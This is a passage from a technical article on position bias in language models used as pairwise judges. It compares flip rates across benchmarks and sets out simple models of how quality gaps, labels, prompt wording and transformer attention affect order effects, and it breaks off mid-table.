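| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% | off |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% | off |

These leans don't show a direction, and their size is also uncertain. For 9 of the 17 judges with both a lean and a flip rate, the lean is more than half the flip rate, which is impossible if a judge must always pick one answer. Ties could explain this, or the published lean may be the full difference between the two kinds of flip, rather than half of it. The second explanation would account for why the lean nearly equals the flip rate for Qwen 3 8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. If it is right, the true leans are half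 as large, and the ranking of the judges stays the same.

I would therefore put more weight on the flip rates, which also distinguish between judges with similar leans. For example, Minimax M2.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lean similarly, but Minimax changed its verdict more than four times as often on MT-Bench.

Some of the verdict changes that follow a swap in answer order are noise. When Claude Opus 4.6 judged each pair three times in the same order, single runs matched the majority verdict 97.9% of the time, so two identical requests disagreed about 4% of the time. Its flip rate, the share of pairs where swapping the answers changed the verdict, was 3.8%. If that rate compares single runs, swapping the answers changed Opus's verdict no more often than repeating the same request. Qwen 3 8B disagreed with itself on about 1% of identical requests but flipped on 18.9% of pairs, so nearly all of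 its flips come from order.

Someone who chooses a judge by its general capability could easily get one of the more biased models. Norman and colleagues write that reasoning and frontier models have systematically lower position bias, and the median lean is about 0.03 for their ten frontier and open-source models, compared with 0.05 for the other eleven. But GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2, both in the frontier group, have the third and fourth largest leans of all 21 models. GPT-5.4 also leans much more than the smaller GPT-5.4-mini.

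### Near-identical stories

Flip rates are far higher on a benchmark that @LechMazur (2026) announced in April. Each judge compares two lightly edited versions of the same story, then does so again in the opposite order. In the first edition, the median model flipped in 45% of decisive pairs, and GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, at 66%. In a later edition with 193 pairs of stories and 36 models, the median flip rate was 41.3%, and models picked the story shown first 64.3% of the time on average.

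A judge with those two later figures would flip towards the first story in about 35% of pairs and towards the second in about 6%. GPT-4's figures in 2023 were close to these, at 30% and 5%, and both tests used texts of similar quality. The old finding of primacy may therefore still describe a typical model judge when the options are nearly equal, although Mistral Large 3 leans towards the second story on the same benchmark.

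GPT-5.4 has a flip rate of 66%. Noise alone can't produce a rate above 50% on average, so order must cause at least some of its flips.

Results for the same model can differ widely. Claude Opus 4.6 had a net lean of 0.004 in Norman and colleagues' data but a flip rate of 30.2% in the later edition of the story benchmark. The difference in measures explains only a small part of this gap, because Opus's flip rate on MT-Bench was 3.8%, about one-eighth of its rate on the story benchmark.

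Most of the rest probably comes from the texts being compared. MT-Bench pairs answers from different models, which often differ visibly in quality, while the stories are nearly the same text. Verdicts on close pairs tend to flip more because a small position bias is enough to change the winner.

Ties could widen the gap further. @LechMazur counts flips among decisive pairs, while Norman and colleagues' MT-Bench test allowed ties. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs, declares a tie in both orders for 88, and reverses its choice in 4 of the other 12. Its flip rate is 4% of all pairs but 33% of decisive ones, so the choice of denominator alone can produce a difference as large as the one for Opus. The reasoning settings also differed between the two tests, so it is impossible to tell how much each cause contributes to the gap.

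GPT-5.4 flipped more often than Opus on both tests, about three times as often on MT-Bench and about twice as often on the stories, although GPT-5.4's story figure comes from the earlier edition. A flip rate from one dataset may therefore help to rank judges for another, but it is a poor guide to how often they will flip there.

### The same model on summaries

A test on summaries shows that even the ranking can fail. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) converted SummEval, a collection of summaries with human scores, into about 1,000 pairs. Three models judged each pair in both orders at temperature 0. The table shows the number of pairs in which the verdict changed with the order.

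| Judge | Chose the second summary both times | Chose the first summary both times | Other changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 794 | 1 | 113 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 273 | 27 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68 | 38 | 36 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict in about nine pairs out of ten when the two summaries were swapped, nearly always because it chose whichever came second. On MT-Bench, it changed its verdict in 12.3% of pairs, slightly less often than GPT-4o-mini. Someone who picked Haiku over GPT-4o-mini because of the MT-Bench figures would have got a judge that was almost useless for these summaries when each pair was judged in only one order.

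Norman and colleagues found that Anthropic's models had the lowest average position bias of any provider, with Haiku 4.5 among the three models in that average. The summaries don't contradict that result, but they show that it is a poor guide to bias on other material. The older Claude 3 Haiku also leaned heavily towards the second answer on DevBench, and much less on MT-Bench. Two models are too few to establish a trait of the Haiku family, but the resemblance is a good reason to test any Haiku model in both orders before using it.

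Zhang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model with an order term for each judge. The term is added to the advantage of whichever summary comes first, so a negative value means recency. In their model, two summaries of equal quality have these odds when the judge doesn't declare a tie:

odds of choosing the first over the second = e^(2β)

The order term β was about −2.35 for Haiku, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. For two equally good summaries, the fitted chances of choosing the second are therefore about 99%, 76% and 55%.

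The raw counts suggest that DeepSeek-V4-Flash has a small position lean. Its 106 flips split 68 to 38, and fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly only about once in 200 tries. The practical effect is minor, a difference of 30 pairs in about 1,000. Zhang and colleagues describe the model as effectively unaffected by position, however, because the plausible range for its order term includes zero.

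GPT-4o-mini clearly favoured the second summary. Its lean on MT-Bench was 0.047, but that figure doesn't indicate direction, so we can't tell from it whether the model favours the second position there too. Supporting a claim that GPT-4o-mini favours the first position would require judging pairs in both orders, or at least in random order.

### Does built-in reasoning help?

A judge that reasons before giving its verdict can go back over both answers, which might reduce the influence of order. The best evidence comes from running the same model on the same pairs with reasoning on and off. In the story benchmark's comparisons of this kind, Grok 4.20 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 flipped less with reasoning on, while GPT-5.4 flipped more.

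Reasoning may have made GPT-5.4's verdicts noisier rather than more biased, since a model that reasons can reach a different conclusion each time it runs. The effect of order could be unchanged or even smaller. The results for o1-mini, an early reasoning model, fit this idea. Its flip rate on MT-Bench was the same as GPT-4o's, but most of its flips could be ordinary disagreement between runs. To separate noise from bias in GPT-5.4, researchers would have to repeat each request in the same order, with reasoning on and off.

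Norman and colleagues predicted that three "thinking-architecture" models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, would all have a lean below 0.05. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro did, and they took this as evidence that a thinking architecture does not reliably reduce position bias. But they had switched reasoning off for the other two models and limited Gemini to 128 tokens, or roughly a hundred words, so their results may not show whether reasoning reduces the bias.

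The same problem affects their comparison within the Gemini family. Gemini 2.5 Flash leaned more than 60 times as much as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Flash ran without reasoning and Pro ran with up to 128 reasoning tokens. The difference could come from the models, the reasoning or both.

Comparing all the judges also doesn't settle whether reasoning reduces the lean. The four that kept some reasoning (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Minimax M2.7 and GPT-oss 120B) had low leans, between 0.002 and 0.038, but four Claude models without reasoning had similar leans, between 0.004 and 0.041. Minimax also had one of the highest flip rates on MT-Bench despite its reasoning.

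A better design is not hard to set up. *Prompt Template Positional Bias Testing*, a guide to a software package for pairwise comparisons, describes submitting every pair in forward and reverse order, then calculating consistency separately for each combination of prompt template, provider, model and thinking setting. Comparing combinations that differ only in thinking setting shows how that setting affects consistency, and adding same-order repeats would show how much of any change is noise. Until more models have been tested this way, the safest assumption is that turning reasoning on can raise or lower a judge's flip rate.

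## How does the quality gap between the answers change the bias?

Claude Opus 4.6 flipped about eight times as often on near-identical stories as on MT-Bench. A simple model shows how the closeness of the answers could produce such a difference without any change in the judge. Let d be the difference in quality that the judge sees between the first answer and the second, and let b be a push from position. Then:

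log-odds of choosing the first answer = d + b

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of choosing the first answer divided by the chance of choosing the second. Swapping the answers reverses the sign of d and leaves b unchanged. In the notation Zhang and colleagues used for the order term they fitted to judges of summaries, b is 2β.

Suppose the push is 1, so that the judge picks the first of two equal answers 73% of the time.

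| Gap the judge sees | Better answer wins, no push | Wins when shown first | Wins when shown second | Chance of an order flip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 55% | 77% | 31% | 60% |
| 2 | 88% | 95% | 73% | 29% |
| 4 | 98% | 99% | 95% | 5% |

With a gap of 0.2, the better answer usually loses if it comes second. With a gap of 4, coming second lowers its chance of winning by only 4 points. The bias toward the first answer is the same size in every row, so a judge can be equally biased on all pairs and still change its verdict mostly on the close ones when the order is swapped. A judge with no randomness would change its verdict whenever the gap was smaller than the bias, and never otherwise.

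A flip rate therefore depends on the mix of quality gaps among the pairs. If 80% of the pairs have a gap of 4 and the rest have a gap of 0.2, this judge flips on 16% of all pairs. If the proportions are reversed, it flips on 49%.

### A gap taken from the judge's own verdicts

Shi and colleagues tested how the quality gap relates to position consistency on MT-Bench and DevBench. For all their judges, consistency was lowest when a model and its baseline won about equally often, and rose as one won more often than the other, though with many exceptions. They conclude that the quality gap strongly affects position bias.

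Their measure of the gap makes this conclusion hard to assess. They first calculate a model's overall win rate, in which a win in both orders counts as one and a consistent tie or a flipped pair counts as half. The gap is the distance of this win rate from one half. Let W be the share of pairs the model wins in both orders and L the share it loses in both. The ties and flips cancel out, which leaves:

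gap = |W − L| / 2

Part of the reported relation between the quality gap and position consistency is arithmetic. W and L together can't exceed the position consistency, so the gap can't exceed half of it. A set of pairs with a gap of 0.4 must therefore have a consistency of at least 80%, and a judge that flips on half the pairs can't produce a gap above 0.25.

Even a judge that tosses a coin without reading the answers would show some link between consistency and the quality gap. If it compares two models on ten questions, the number in each MT-Bench task, the average gap is 0.05 when it happens to be consistent on two questions and 0.11 when it happens to be consistent on eight.

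The same limit applies to preference fairness, which can't be further from zero than the flip rate. At a gap of 0.4, it must lie between −0.2 and +0.2. Shi and colleagues found that judgments generally became fairer as the gap grew, most visibly for Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet, while the GPT models stayed near zero at every gap. The limit alone would bring any strongly biased judge's score closer to zero as the gap grew.

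Counting flipped pairs as ties made sense because a win rate based only on consistent pairs leaves out the close cases, which are the ones of interest. But 15 judges compared the same pairs, so each judge's quality gap could have been calculated from the other 14 judges' verdicts. That would have kept the close cases and removed the arithmetic link. The claim may well be right, but we can't tell from these data how strong the relation is.

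### Review scores as an outside measure

Peer review provides a gap that doesn't depend on the judge. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science*, had a model compare papers submitted to the same conference. The model read structured summaries of both papers and decided whether one was superior on each of 20 points, such as theoretical rigour or clear presentation. Consistency was the share of the 20 judgments that stayed the same when the papers swapped places. Across 5,000 pairs, the fitted line was:

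consistency = 0.74 + 0.01 × gap in review scores

Each extra point in the review-score gap between two answers went with about one percentage point more consistency. This relationship is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap explained only 1.5% of the variation in consistency between pairs.

One reason for the weak relation is that Bao and colleagues left out close pairs. To limit position bias, they used only pairs of papers whose scores differed by more than one standard deviation within their conference. In the log-odds model, the omitted pairs have the most flips.

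This can't be the whole explanation, because the judgments were only 77% consistent on average, even though reviewers had clearly separated the papers. Some of the inconsistency may be noise, but the differences the model had to judge were probably often small too. A paper can score two points higher than another without being more rigorous or better presented, and the summaries may have left out what impressed the reviewers.

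### A real gap that the judge can't see

In *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*, Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino took 7,609 Italian questions about short passages, each with a correct answer, and had Gemini 2 write a plausible wrong answer to each. Five models then chose between the two answers in both orders, with and without the passage in the prompt. The answers were the same in both conditions, but the correct one is much harder to recognise without the passage. The table shows how often each model chose the correct answer.

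| Model | With passage, right answer first | With passage, right answer second | No passage, right answer first | No passage, right answer second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0% | 84.6% | 66.2% | 28.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 91.8% | 90.7% | 69.5% | 66.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 93.0% | 90.9% | 76.5% | 61.2% |
| Gemini 2 | 93.0% | 91.3% | 69.3% | 76.2% |
| Phi-4 14B | 92.3% | 91.2% | 63.7% | 76.1% |

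Order mattered more without the passage for all five models. For Llama, order made a difference of 9 points with the passage and 37 without it, or about 32 if we leave out its many unusable replies. For the other four, the difference was at most about 2 points with the passage and between 3 and 15 without it.

Gemma's results closely matched the simple model. Its accuracies imply a push of about 0.07 both with and without the passage, and the difference between the orders tripled without the passage only because the gap it could detect had shrunk. But Gemini 2 and Phi-4 went from slightly favouring the first answer when given the passage to clearly favouring the second without it, a reversal that a fixed push can't produce. The missing evidence may not be the only cause, because the researchers also changed the instruction when they removed the passage, telling the models to pick the more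 plausible answer if neither seemed correct.

Three levels of uncertainty can't establish Labruna and colleagues' claim that the bias grows exponentially with uncertainty. At the third level, both answers were irrelevant to the question and neither was right, so it isn't a further step on the same scale.

Judging benchmarks show the same difference between a real gap and a visible one. JudgeBench pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one, the largest possible gap in correctness, while MT-Bench answers often differ only in how much people like them. Norman and colleagues found a higher median flip rate on JudgeBench (0.17) than on MT-Bench (0.09), the opposite of what we would expect if the real gap were what mattered. Llama 3.3 70B had the steepest rise, from 7.7% on MT-Bench to 25.3% on JudgeBench.

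Some of the increase in flip rate is noise. When GLM-5, a model from Zhipu, received the same request twice, its verdicts disagreed on about 7% of MT-Bench pairs and 16% of JudgeBench pairs. Its flip rate rose from 9.6% to 22.7% between the two benchmarks, so noise could account for most of the rise. Noise could not explain most of the rise for GPT-4o-mini, which disagreed with itself on at most 12% of identical JudgeBench requests but flipped on 38%. A small visible gap between the answers should increase both kinds of inconsistency, because chance and position then have more influence on the verdict.

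Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro instead flipped less often on JudgeBench, each on about 2% of pairs. That is seven or eight flips each out of 350 pairs, so the decreases are uncertain. The more informative result is that neither judge flipped more often, even though most others did.

These two judges were also the most accurate, matching JudgeBench's labels on about 96% of pairs, while GPT-4o-mini matched 68% and Llama 3.3 70B matched 66%. Across the 17 judges with figures for both accuracy and flip rate, the more accurate judges tended to have lower flip rates (rank correlation of about −0.9).

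Flips themselves lower accuracy, because a flipped pair is right in only one of the two orders. To remove that effect, we can estimate accuracy on the stable pairs alone:

accuracy on stable pairs = (accuracy − flip rate / 2) / (1 − flip rate)

This gives about 97% for Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 78% for GPT-4o-mini and 72% for Llama 3.3 70B. These estimates are rough because the accuracies and flip rates come from separate runs. But the differences are too large to be explained by the flips, so the judges that flipped least were also better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

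### First among good options, later among poor ones

In the results so far, the gap between two answers has changed how much position matters. The overall quality of the pair may also change which position wins. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) had models choose the stronger of two résumés or the better of two wall colours for a child's room. They sorted the options into four quality tiers and compared options within a tier, choosing pairs in which the model didn't consistently prefer either one. The main experiments used GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B, and a later run with colours added Claude 4 Sonnet.

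The table gives the first-pick share at temperature 1. Each figure for colours comes from 100 choices and each figure for résumés from 192.

| Judge | Options | Best tier | Second tier | Third tier | Worst tier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | Colours | 98% | 89% | 31% | 21% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Colours | 73% | 15% | 20% | 15% |
| Llama 3 8B | Colours | 72% | 86% | 60% | 16% |
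| Claude 4 Sonnet | Colours | 91% | 16% | 4% | 2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Résumés | 100% | 23% | 3% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Résumés | 63% | 11% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | Résumés | 82% | 83% | 8% | 0% |

In every row, the judge favoured the first option in the best tier and the second option in the worst, but the point where it switched varied. With résumés, GPT-4o-mini and Haiku switched below the top tier, while Llama switched below the second tier.

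The effects are very large, but they are based on few pairs. Each figure for colours comes from a single pair, shown 50 times in each order. The 98%, for example, is for Aqua Mist and Soft Sky Blue. Repeating the question shows how GPT-4o-mini treats those two colours, but it is weak evidence about good colours in general. The résumé figures combine one pair of résumés from each of four professions, with varying names. The pairs were also chosen to be evenly matched, which makes the effect of position look larger than it would in an ordinary set. The best evidence for the pattern is that it recurs across four models and two kinds of material.

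Judges sometimes preferred one of two evenly matched options. Yin and colleagues repeated the comparison 600 times for each pair at temperature 1 and found a significant preference in 8 of 12 colour pairs and 5 of 12 résumé pairs. In one pair, the judge chose one résumé 1.5 times as often as the other. At temperature 0, position had almost completely hidden such preferences in the colour pairs, with judges choosing the same position at least 98% of the time. Order could therefore do more than break ties, since it could make a judge pick the option it otherwise chose less often.

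The simple model needs one change to fit these results, which is to let the push depend on the average quality of the pair. Measure the quality of each option, q₁ and q₂, from the level at which the judge switches, and let c be the strength of the effect:

log-odds of choosing the first = (q₁ − q₂) + c × (q₁ + q₂)/2

Rearranging gives (1 + c/2) × q₁ − (1 − c/2) × q₂, so a push that grows with quality is the same as giving the first option's quality more weight than the second's. With c = 0.5, the weights are 1.25 and 0.75. The judge then picks the first option 73% of the time when both are good, at +2, but only 27% of the time when both are poor, at −2, because the first option's faults count more.

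Yin and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody had reported this shift in people. Direction of comparison produces a related shift in people, but with the weights reversed, so they favour the last of two good options. The models' pattern is closer to what declining attention to a written list would predict, although this similarity doesn't show that the cause is the same. The human effect also depends on the features that only one option has, which may be good or bad whatever the option's overall quality. Comparing two excellent résumés that each have a different flaw would help separate the explanations.

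Other material doesn't follow the pattern. When Labruna and colleagues offered two irrelevant answers to a question, three of the five models favoured the first, including Llama 3.1 8B, whose predecessor always picked the second of two weak résumés. They also tested 807 pairs of similar replies from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. One reply in each pair had changed the poster's mind, so at least some were good, yet all five models favoured whichever reply came second. Gemma picked the successful reply 82% of the time when it came second and 30% when it came first. The researchers suggest this is because the stronger argument in online debates often answers a weaker one. They had also removed the original post, which made the choice harder.

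The evidence supports measuring the lean towards the first answer separately for strong and weak pairs, as with human raters. Yin and colleagues propose treating this lean as a sign that both answers are good, which would be unwise given the same evidence.

### Convincing wrong answers

On hard questions, a wrong answer can look as good as the right one, or better. If the earlier judge with a push of 1 rates the wrong answer better by 0.5, the right answer wins 62% of the time when it comes first and 18% when it comes second, so whether the judge gets the question right depends largely on the order.

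If the wrong answer is more convincing and the judge rates it as better by 3, the right answer wins 12% of the time when shown first and 2% when shown second. Swapping the order changes the verdict on only about 13% of such pairs, and the verdict is almost always wrong. A low flip rate shows that the judge finds a clear difference between the answers, but it may still favour the wrong one. This could explain the stable but wrong verdicts in *Will the Judge Flip?*.

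A flip rate measured on easier questions is likely to understate how often a judge flips when it compares two strong models on difficult questions. Testing the judge on questions of similar difficulty with known answers would show both how often it flips and how often it is consistently wrong. Giving the judge the relevant evidence can reduce both problems. When the prompt included the relevant passage, all five models that Labruna and colleagues tested chose the right answer at least 84% of the time in either order.

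## What in the prompt changes the bias, and what in the model causes it?

In Labruna and colleagues' tests, giving a judge the source passage reduced order effects because the passage was evidence about which answer was right. Other parts of a prompt, such as the names of the answers, instructions about order, worked examples and the form of the verdict, add no evidence but can still change how often verdicts flip, and sometimes which position wins.

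### Labels

Most prompts label the answers, often "A" and "B", so that the judge can name its choice. *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, by Padolsey, reports tests of these labels by the Collective Intelligence Project. Across eight models, judges chose "Response B" over "Response A" about 61% of the time. Small changes in wording or label style, such as writing "(A)" and "(B)", could shift the preference by 5–10 points or more. Codes with no natural order, such as "ID_123", reduced the preference for B by 4–7 points.

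If that reduction applies to the 61%, neutral codes removed about half of an 11-point lean. The estimate is rough because Padolsey gives only summary figures.

The renaming test by Zheng and colleagues has a stronger design, since the judges saw the same 80 pairs in both orders under each set of names. Renaming the assistants reversed Claude-v1's lean, left GPT-4's almost unchanged, and reduced GPT-3.5's net lean towards the first answer from about 24 points to 16. Under the new names, GPT-3.5 favoured the first answer in 38.8% of pairs and the second in 6.2%.

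### Telling a place from a label

Guan, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *The Order Effect*, asked GPT-4o mini who was smarter, a son who builds a Lego castle from instructions or a daughter who designs a garden to go with it. The model chose whichever child was option "a". With one trial in each order, this is only an anecdote, but it illustrates a problem with ordinary swaps. Option "a" was also listed first both times, so the model could have favoured either the position or the letter.

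Separating the effect of an answer's label from the effect of its position requires swapping the labels and the answers independently, which gives four prompts for each pair of answers, X and Y. The figures below are invented, for a judge that compares 100 pairs under each condition.

| Condition | First answer | Second answer | X wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | X, labelled A | Y, labelled B | 73% |
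| 2 | X, labelled B | Y, labelled A | 61% |
| 3 | Y, labelled A | X, labelled B | 37% |
| 4 | Y, labelled B | X, labelled A | 49% |

We can now calculate each preference from the averages:

- Place: X wins 67% on average when it comes first (conditions 1 and 2) and 43% when it comes second (3 and 4). Half the difference is 12 points towards the first place.
- Label: X wins 61% on average as A (conditions 1 and 4) and 49% as B (2 and 3). Half the difference is 6 points towards the letter A.
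- Quality: X wins 55% on average over all four conditions, which is the estimate with both preferences balanced out.

An ordinary swap uses only conditions 1 and 3, where X would win 73% and 37% of the time. A researcher would report an 18-point position bias, although a third of it comes from the letter. A judge with no position preference and an 18-point preference for the letter A would give the same two results. The two judges would differ only in the other two conditions, where this second judge would choose X 37% of the time as B in first place and 73% of the time as A in second place.

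As a check, conditions 1 and 3 should have the same average as conditions 2 and 4. Both averages are 55% here. If the second were much closer to 50%, that would probably mean that putting B before A makes the judge worse at telling the answers apart. When the shares are close to 0% or 100%, the same subtractions work better on log-odds.

One renaming isn't enough to determine what Claude-v1 preferred. Its lean changed from 37.5 points towards the first answer to about 9 points towards the second. If the new names were neutral, it preferred the second place by about 9 points, and the old names had added about 46 points towards the first. If the renaming exchanged the two names, it preferred the first place by about 14 points and the name "Assistant A" by about 23. The name mattered more than the place in both cases, but the inferred direction of the place preference depends on what the new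 names were.

### Telling the judge to ignore order

Many judge prompts include an instruction to ignore the order of the answers. Padolsey tested this most directly, by comparing prompts with and without it. With "(A)" and "(B)" as labels, telling judges to avoid position bias made them choose the second option over 5 points more often. The effect differed with other labels. In one setup that had been more balanced, judges given the instruction chose option A only 26.6% of the time.

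Zheng and colleagues' results fit a weak effect. They tried a shorter prompt that left out both the order instruction and the request for an explanation. GPT-4 was consistent on 62.5% of the 80 pairs with the short prompt and 65.0% with the full one, a difference of two pairs. With the short prompt, GPT-3.5 was consistent on six fewer pairs and Claude-v1 on one fewer. Because the short prompt removed both parts at once, their effects could also have cancelled out.

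The wording of the instruction about order seems to matter little on average. *Prompt Template Positional Bias Testing* tested 15 combinations of model and thinking setting on all 190 pairs of 20 short texts, in both orders, with five prompt templates. Average consistency was 89.4% for the template that asked the model to "mentally shuffle" the texts and 89.3% for one that just said the order was random. The other three averaged between 87.0% and 89.3%. All five templates included an instruction about order, so the experiment can't show whether having one helps.

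These averages hide large changes in individual models. With the shuffling template, DeepSeek-V3 flipped on 24 pairs, and the published shares imply that it chose the first text in all 24. With a template that described the order as arbitrary and listed five steps, it flipped on 22 pairs and chose the second text in 20 of them. Noise can't plausibly explain such lopsided splits in opposite directions.

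The two templates also differed in their labels, layout and steps, so we can't tell which change reversed the bias. But because it reversed, a statement such as "DeepSeek-V3 favours the first answer" is incomplete unless it specifies the prompt.

### Worked examples

Zheng and colleagues also added three sample judgments to the prompt: one where A was better, one where B was better, and one tie. All three judges became more consistent.

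| Judge | Consistent, no examples | Consistent, with examples | Favoured first, with examples | Favoured second, with examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 77.5% | 10.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 55.0% | 16.2% | 28.7% |
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 63.7% | 21.2% | 11.2% |

The examples almost eliminated GPT-4's net lean, but GPT-4 still flipped on more than a fifth of the pairs. Zheng and colleagues write that the examples moved GPT-3.5's bias from the first position to the second. Its lean towards the first answer clearly disappeared, but the new lean is less certain. GPT-3.5 flipped towards the second answer 23 times and towards the first 13 times, and fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about one time in eight.

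GPT-4 became more consistent but not a better judge, since its agreement with human raters stayed about the same. Some of the gain in consistency may come from ties, because one of the three examples was a tie, and a judge that declares more ties will give the same verdict in both orders more often.

Guan and colleagues found less benefit from examples. They used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, to measure how well each model's verdicts matched human preferences on 1,958 pairs of long answers from the WebGPT dataset. Without examples, changing the order lowered GPT-4o's F1 from 0.53 to 0.50 and GPT-4o mini's from 0.56 to 0.51. With three examples, GPT-4o's fell from 0.54 to 0.52 and GPT-4o mini's from 0.55 to 0.48.

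I would give more weight to Zheng and colleagues' result, although they had far fewer pairs, because they compared the two verdicts on each pair. Even when a judge is extremely biased, its F1 score can hardly change when the order is swapped. If the preferred answers are evenly divided between first and second place, a judge that always picks the first will be right about half the time in either order.

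### Reasons before the verdict

Victor Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested the effect of asking for reasons separately in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. They used the probabilities a model assigns to the possible verdicts to measure how strongly it favours an answer, and how far this preference shifts when the answers swap places. A shift of 1 is a complete reversal, from certainty about one answer to certainty about the other.

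The table covers comparisons in which the judge must choose a winner. The first figure in each cell is for verdicts preceded by a brief explanation, and the second is for verdicts without one.

| Judge | Benchmark | Average shift | Average squared shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | RewardBench | 0.086 / 0.087 | 0.083 / 0.037 |
| GPT-4o | MT-Bench | 0.108 / 0.132 | 0.100 / 0.056 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RewardBench | 0.357 / 0.329 | 0.193 / 0.154 |
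| Llama 3.1 8B | MT-Bench | 0.312 / 0.355 | 0.174 / 0.172 |

For GPT-4o on RewardBench, order had the same average influence with and without reasons, but that influence was spread differently across pairs. With reasons, the average shift and the average squared shift are nearly equal, which can happen only if almost every shift is close to 0 or 1. GPT-4o therefore reversed its verdict completely on roughly 8% of pairs, and its verdict barely changed on the rest. Without reasons, the figures are about what would result if a fifth of the pairs each shifted by 0.43 and the rest did not shift.

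Victor Wang and colleagues conclude that extreme position bias falls when the model doesn't write an explanation before its verdict. Part of this reduction may come from how they measured the bias. They had the model write one explanation and then took the verdict probabilities, by which point the explanation had usually settled the verdict. If the model had written many explanations for the same prompt, some might have favoured the other answer, and averaging over them would have produced smaller shifts.

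Leaving out the reasons can also lower accuracy. With both orders combined, Llama's accuracy on RewardBench fell from 74.2% to 68.6% without reasons, while GPT-4o's rose from 88.6% to 90.5%. Asking for reasons is therefore a poor way to control order effects, though a small judge may need it for accuracy. Built-in reasoning is a separate setting, and its effect on flips also varies by model.

### Ties and scores

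In Victor Wang and colleagues' tests, when the judges gave reasons, adding a tie option left GPT-4o's average shift almost unchanged on both benchmarks. Llama's rose from 0.357 to 0.683 on RewardBench and from 0.312 to 0.618 on MT-Bench, even though a change from a win to a tie is only half a reversal. The judges answered with ">" or "<", plus "=" for a tie, so one possible explanation is that Llama's preference for a particular symbol became stronger when there were three.

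Asking the model to score each answer instead of picking a winner also had mixed effects. In Zheng and colleagues' test, it raised GPT-3.5's consistency from 46.2% to 55.0% but lowered GPT-4's from 65.0% to 51.2% and Claude-v1's from 23.8% to 20.0%.

### The criterion

None of these experiments changed only the criterion, for example by asking about accuracy in one prompt and style in another. The five-template experiment kept overall quality as the criterion, but one template asked the model to look for faults and pick the text with the fewest.

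Direction of comparison suggests that attention to faults should help the first text, because the second text's faults stand out more. There is no sign of such a shift: the average first-pick share was 46.7% with the fault-finding template and between 45.9% and 47.6% with the other four. The fault-finding template did make some models less consistent. Kimi K2 flipped on 39 of the 190 pairs with this template and on 11 with the one that said the order was random.

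Zheng and colleagues' results by question type are weaker evidence on whether the judging criterion affects the bias. Judges' verdicts were consistent on 86% of pairs for mathematics and coding questions, but only 42% for writing and 36% for the humanities. A judge asked about correctness might therefore flip less often than one asked about style. But the answers differed between question types too, and Norman and colleagues found more flips on a benchmark of correctness than on MT-Bench. A proper test would use the same answers and change only the criterion.

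### Attention and position encodings

The models discussed here are almost all transformers, networks that process text in small units called tokens. In each layer, an operation called attention updates every token with information from other tokens. A causal mask usually limits each token to itself and the tokens before it. The model therefore processes the first answer without information about the second, but can use the first when it processes the second. Swapping the answers changes how the model represents both, even though their wording stays the same.

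Transformers also need position encodings, which represent each token's place in the text. The most common kind, rotary encoding, makes attention depend on the distance between two tokens. It tends to favour nearby text, which would help the second answer because it is closer to the verdict.

Ziqi Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, point out that the attention mask and position encodings are the only parts of a transformer whose results depend on where a piece of text stands, so any order effect must come through them. This argument is sound, but it doesn't explain why a judge favors one position. The model also needs position information to read words in the right order, and it could use that information and still reach the same verdict whichever answer came first.

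Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, analysed how the mask and the encodings work against each other. They proved that, in a simplified network with a causal mask and no position encodings, the share of a token's information that comes from position j after t layers is at most:

C × (1 − (j − 1)ε)^t

Here j is any position after the first, and C and ε are constants between 0 and 1. The bound shrinks with every layer, so eventually almost all the information comes from the first token.

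For example, suppose the first answer, the second answer and the verdict are three tokens, and each takes equal shares of itself and every token before it. After one layer, the verdict contains a third of each. In the next layer, it again takes a third from each token, but the second answer now consists partly of the first, so the first answer counts both directly and through the second.

The right half of the table adds a preference for nearby text, where attention halves with each step back. The rest of each share comes from the verdict token.

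| Layers | First answer, equal attention | Second answer, equal attention | First answer, nearby text favoured | Second answer, nearby text favoured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 14% | 29% |
| 2 | 61% | 28% | 32% | 35% |
| 3 | 79% | 18% | 48% | 33% |

When the model favors nearby text, the second answer leads after one layer and the first leads after three. So the two mechanisms can produce either primacy or recency, depending on their strength and the number of layers.

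These results may not predict which answer a judge prefers. Wu and colleagues proved them only for networks with one attention head per layer and without several parts of a real model. The first token in a judge's prompt usually belongs to the instructions, so a network that followed the theorem to its limit would ignore both answers. And an answer that contributes more information doesn't necessarily win, since the information may be about its mistakes.

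### What happened when researchers changed the model

Ziqi Wang and colleagues tested the role of attention by blocking it between the two answers, so that the model processed the second without access to the first. They kept the position encodings. The table shows how often two judges chose the preferred answer on the reasoning part of RewardBench.

| Judge | Attention between answers | Preferred answer first | Preferred answer second |
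| --- | --- | --- | --- |
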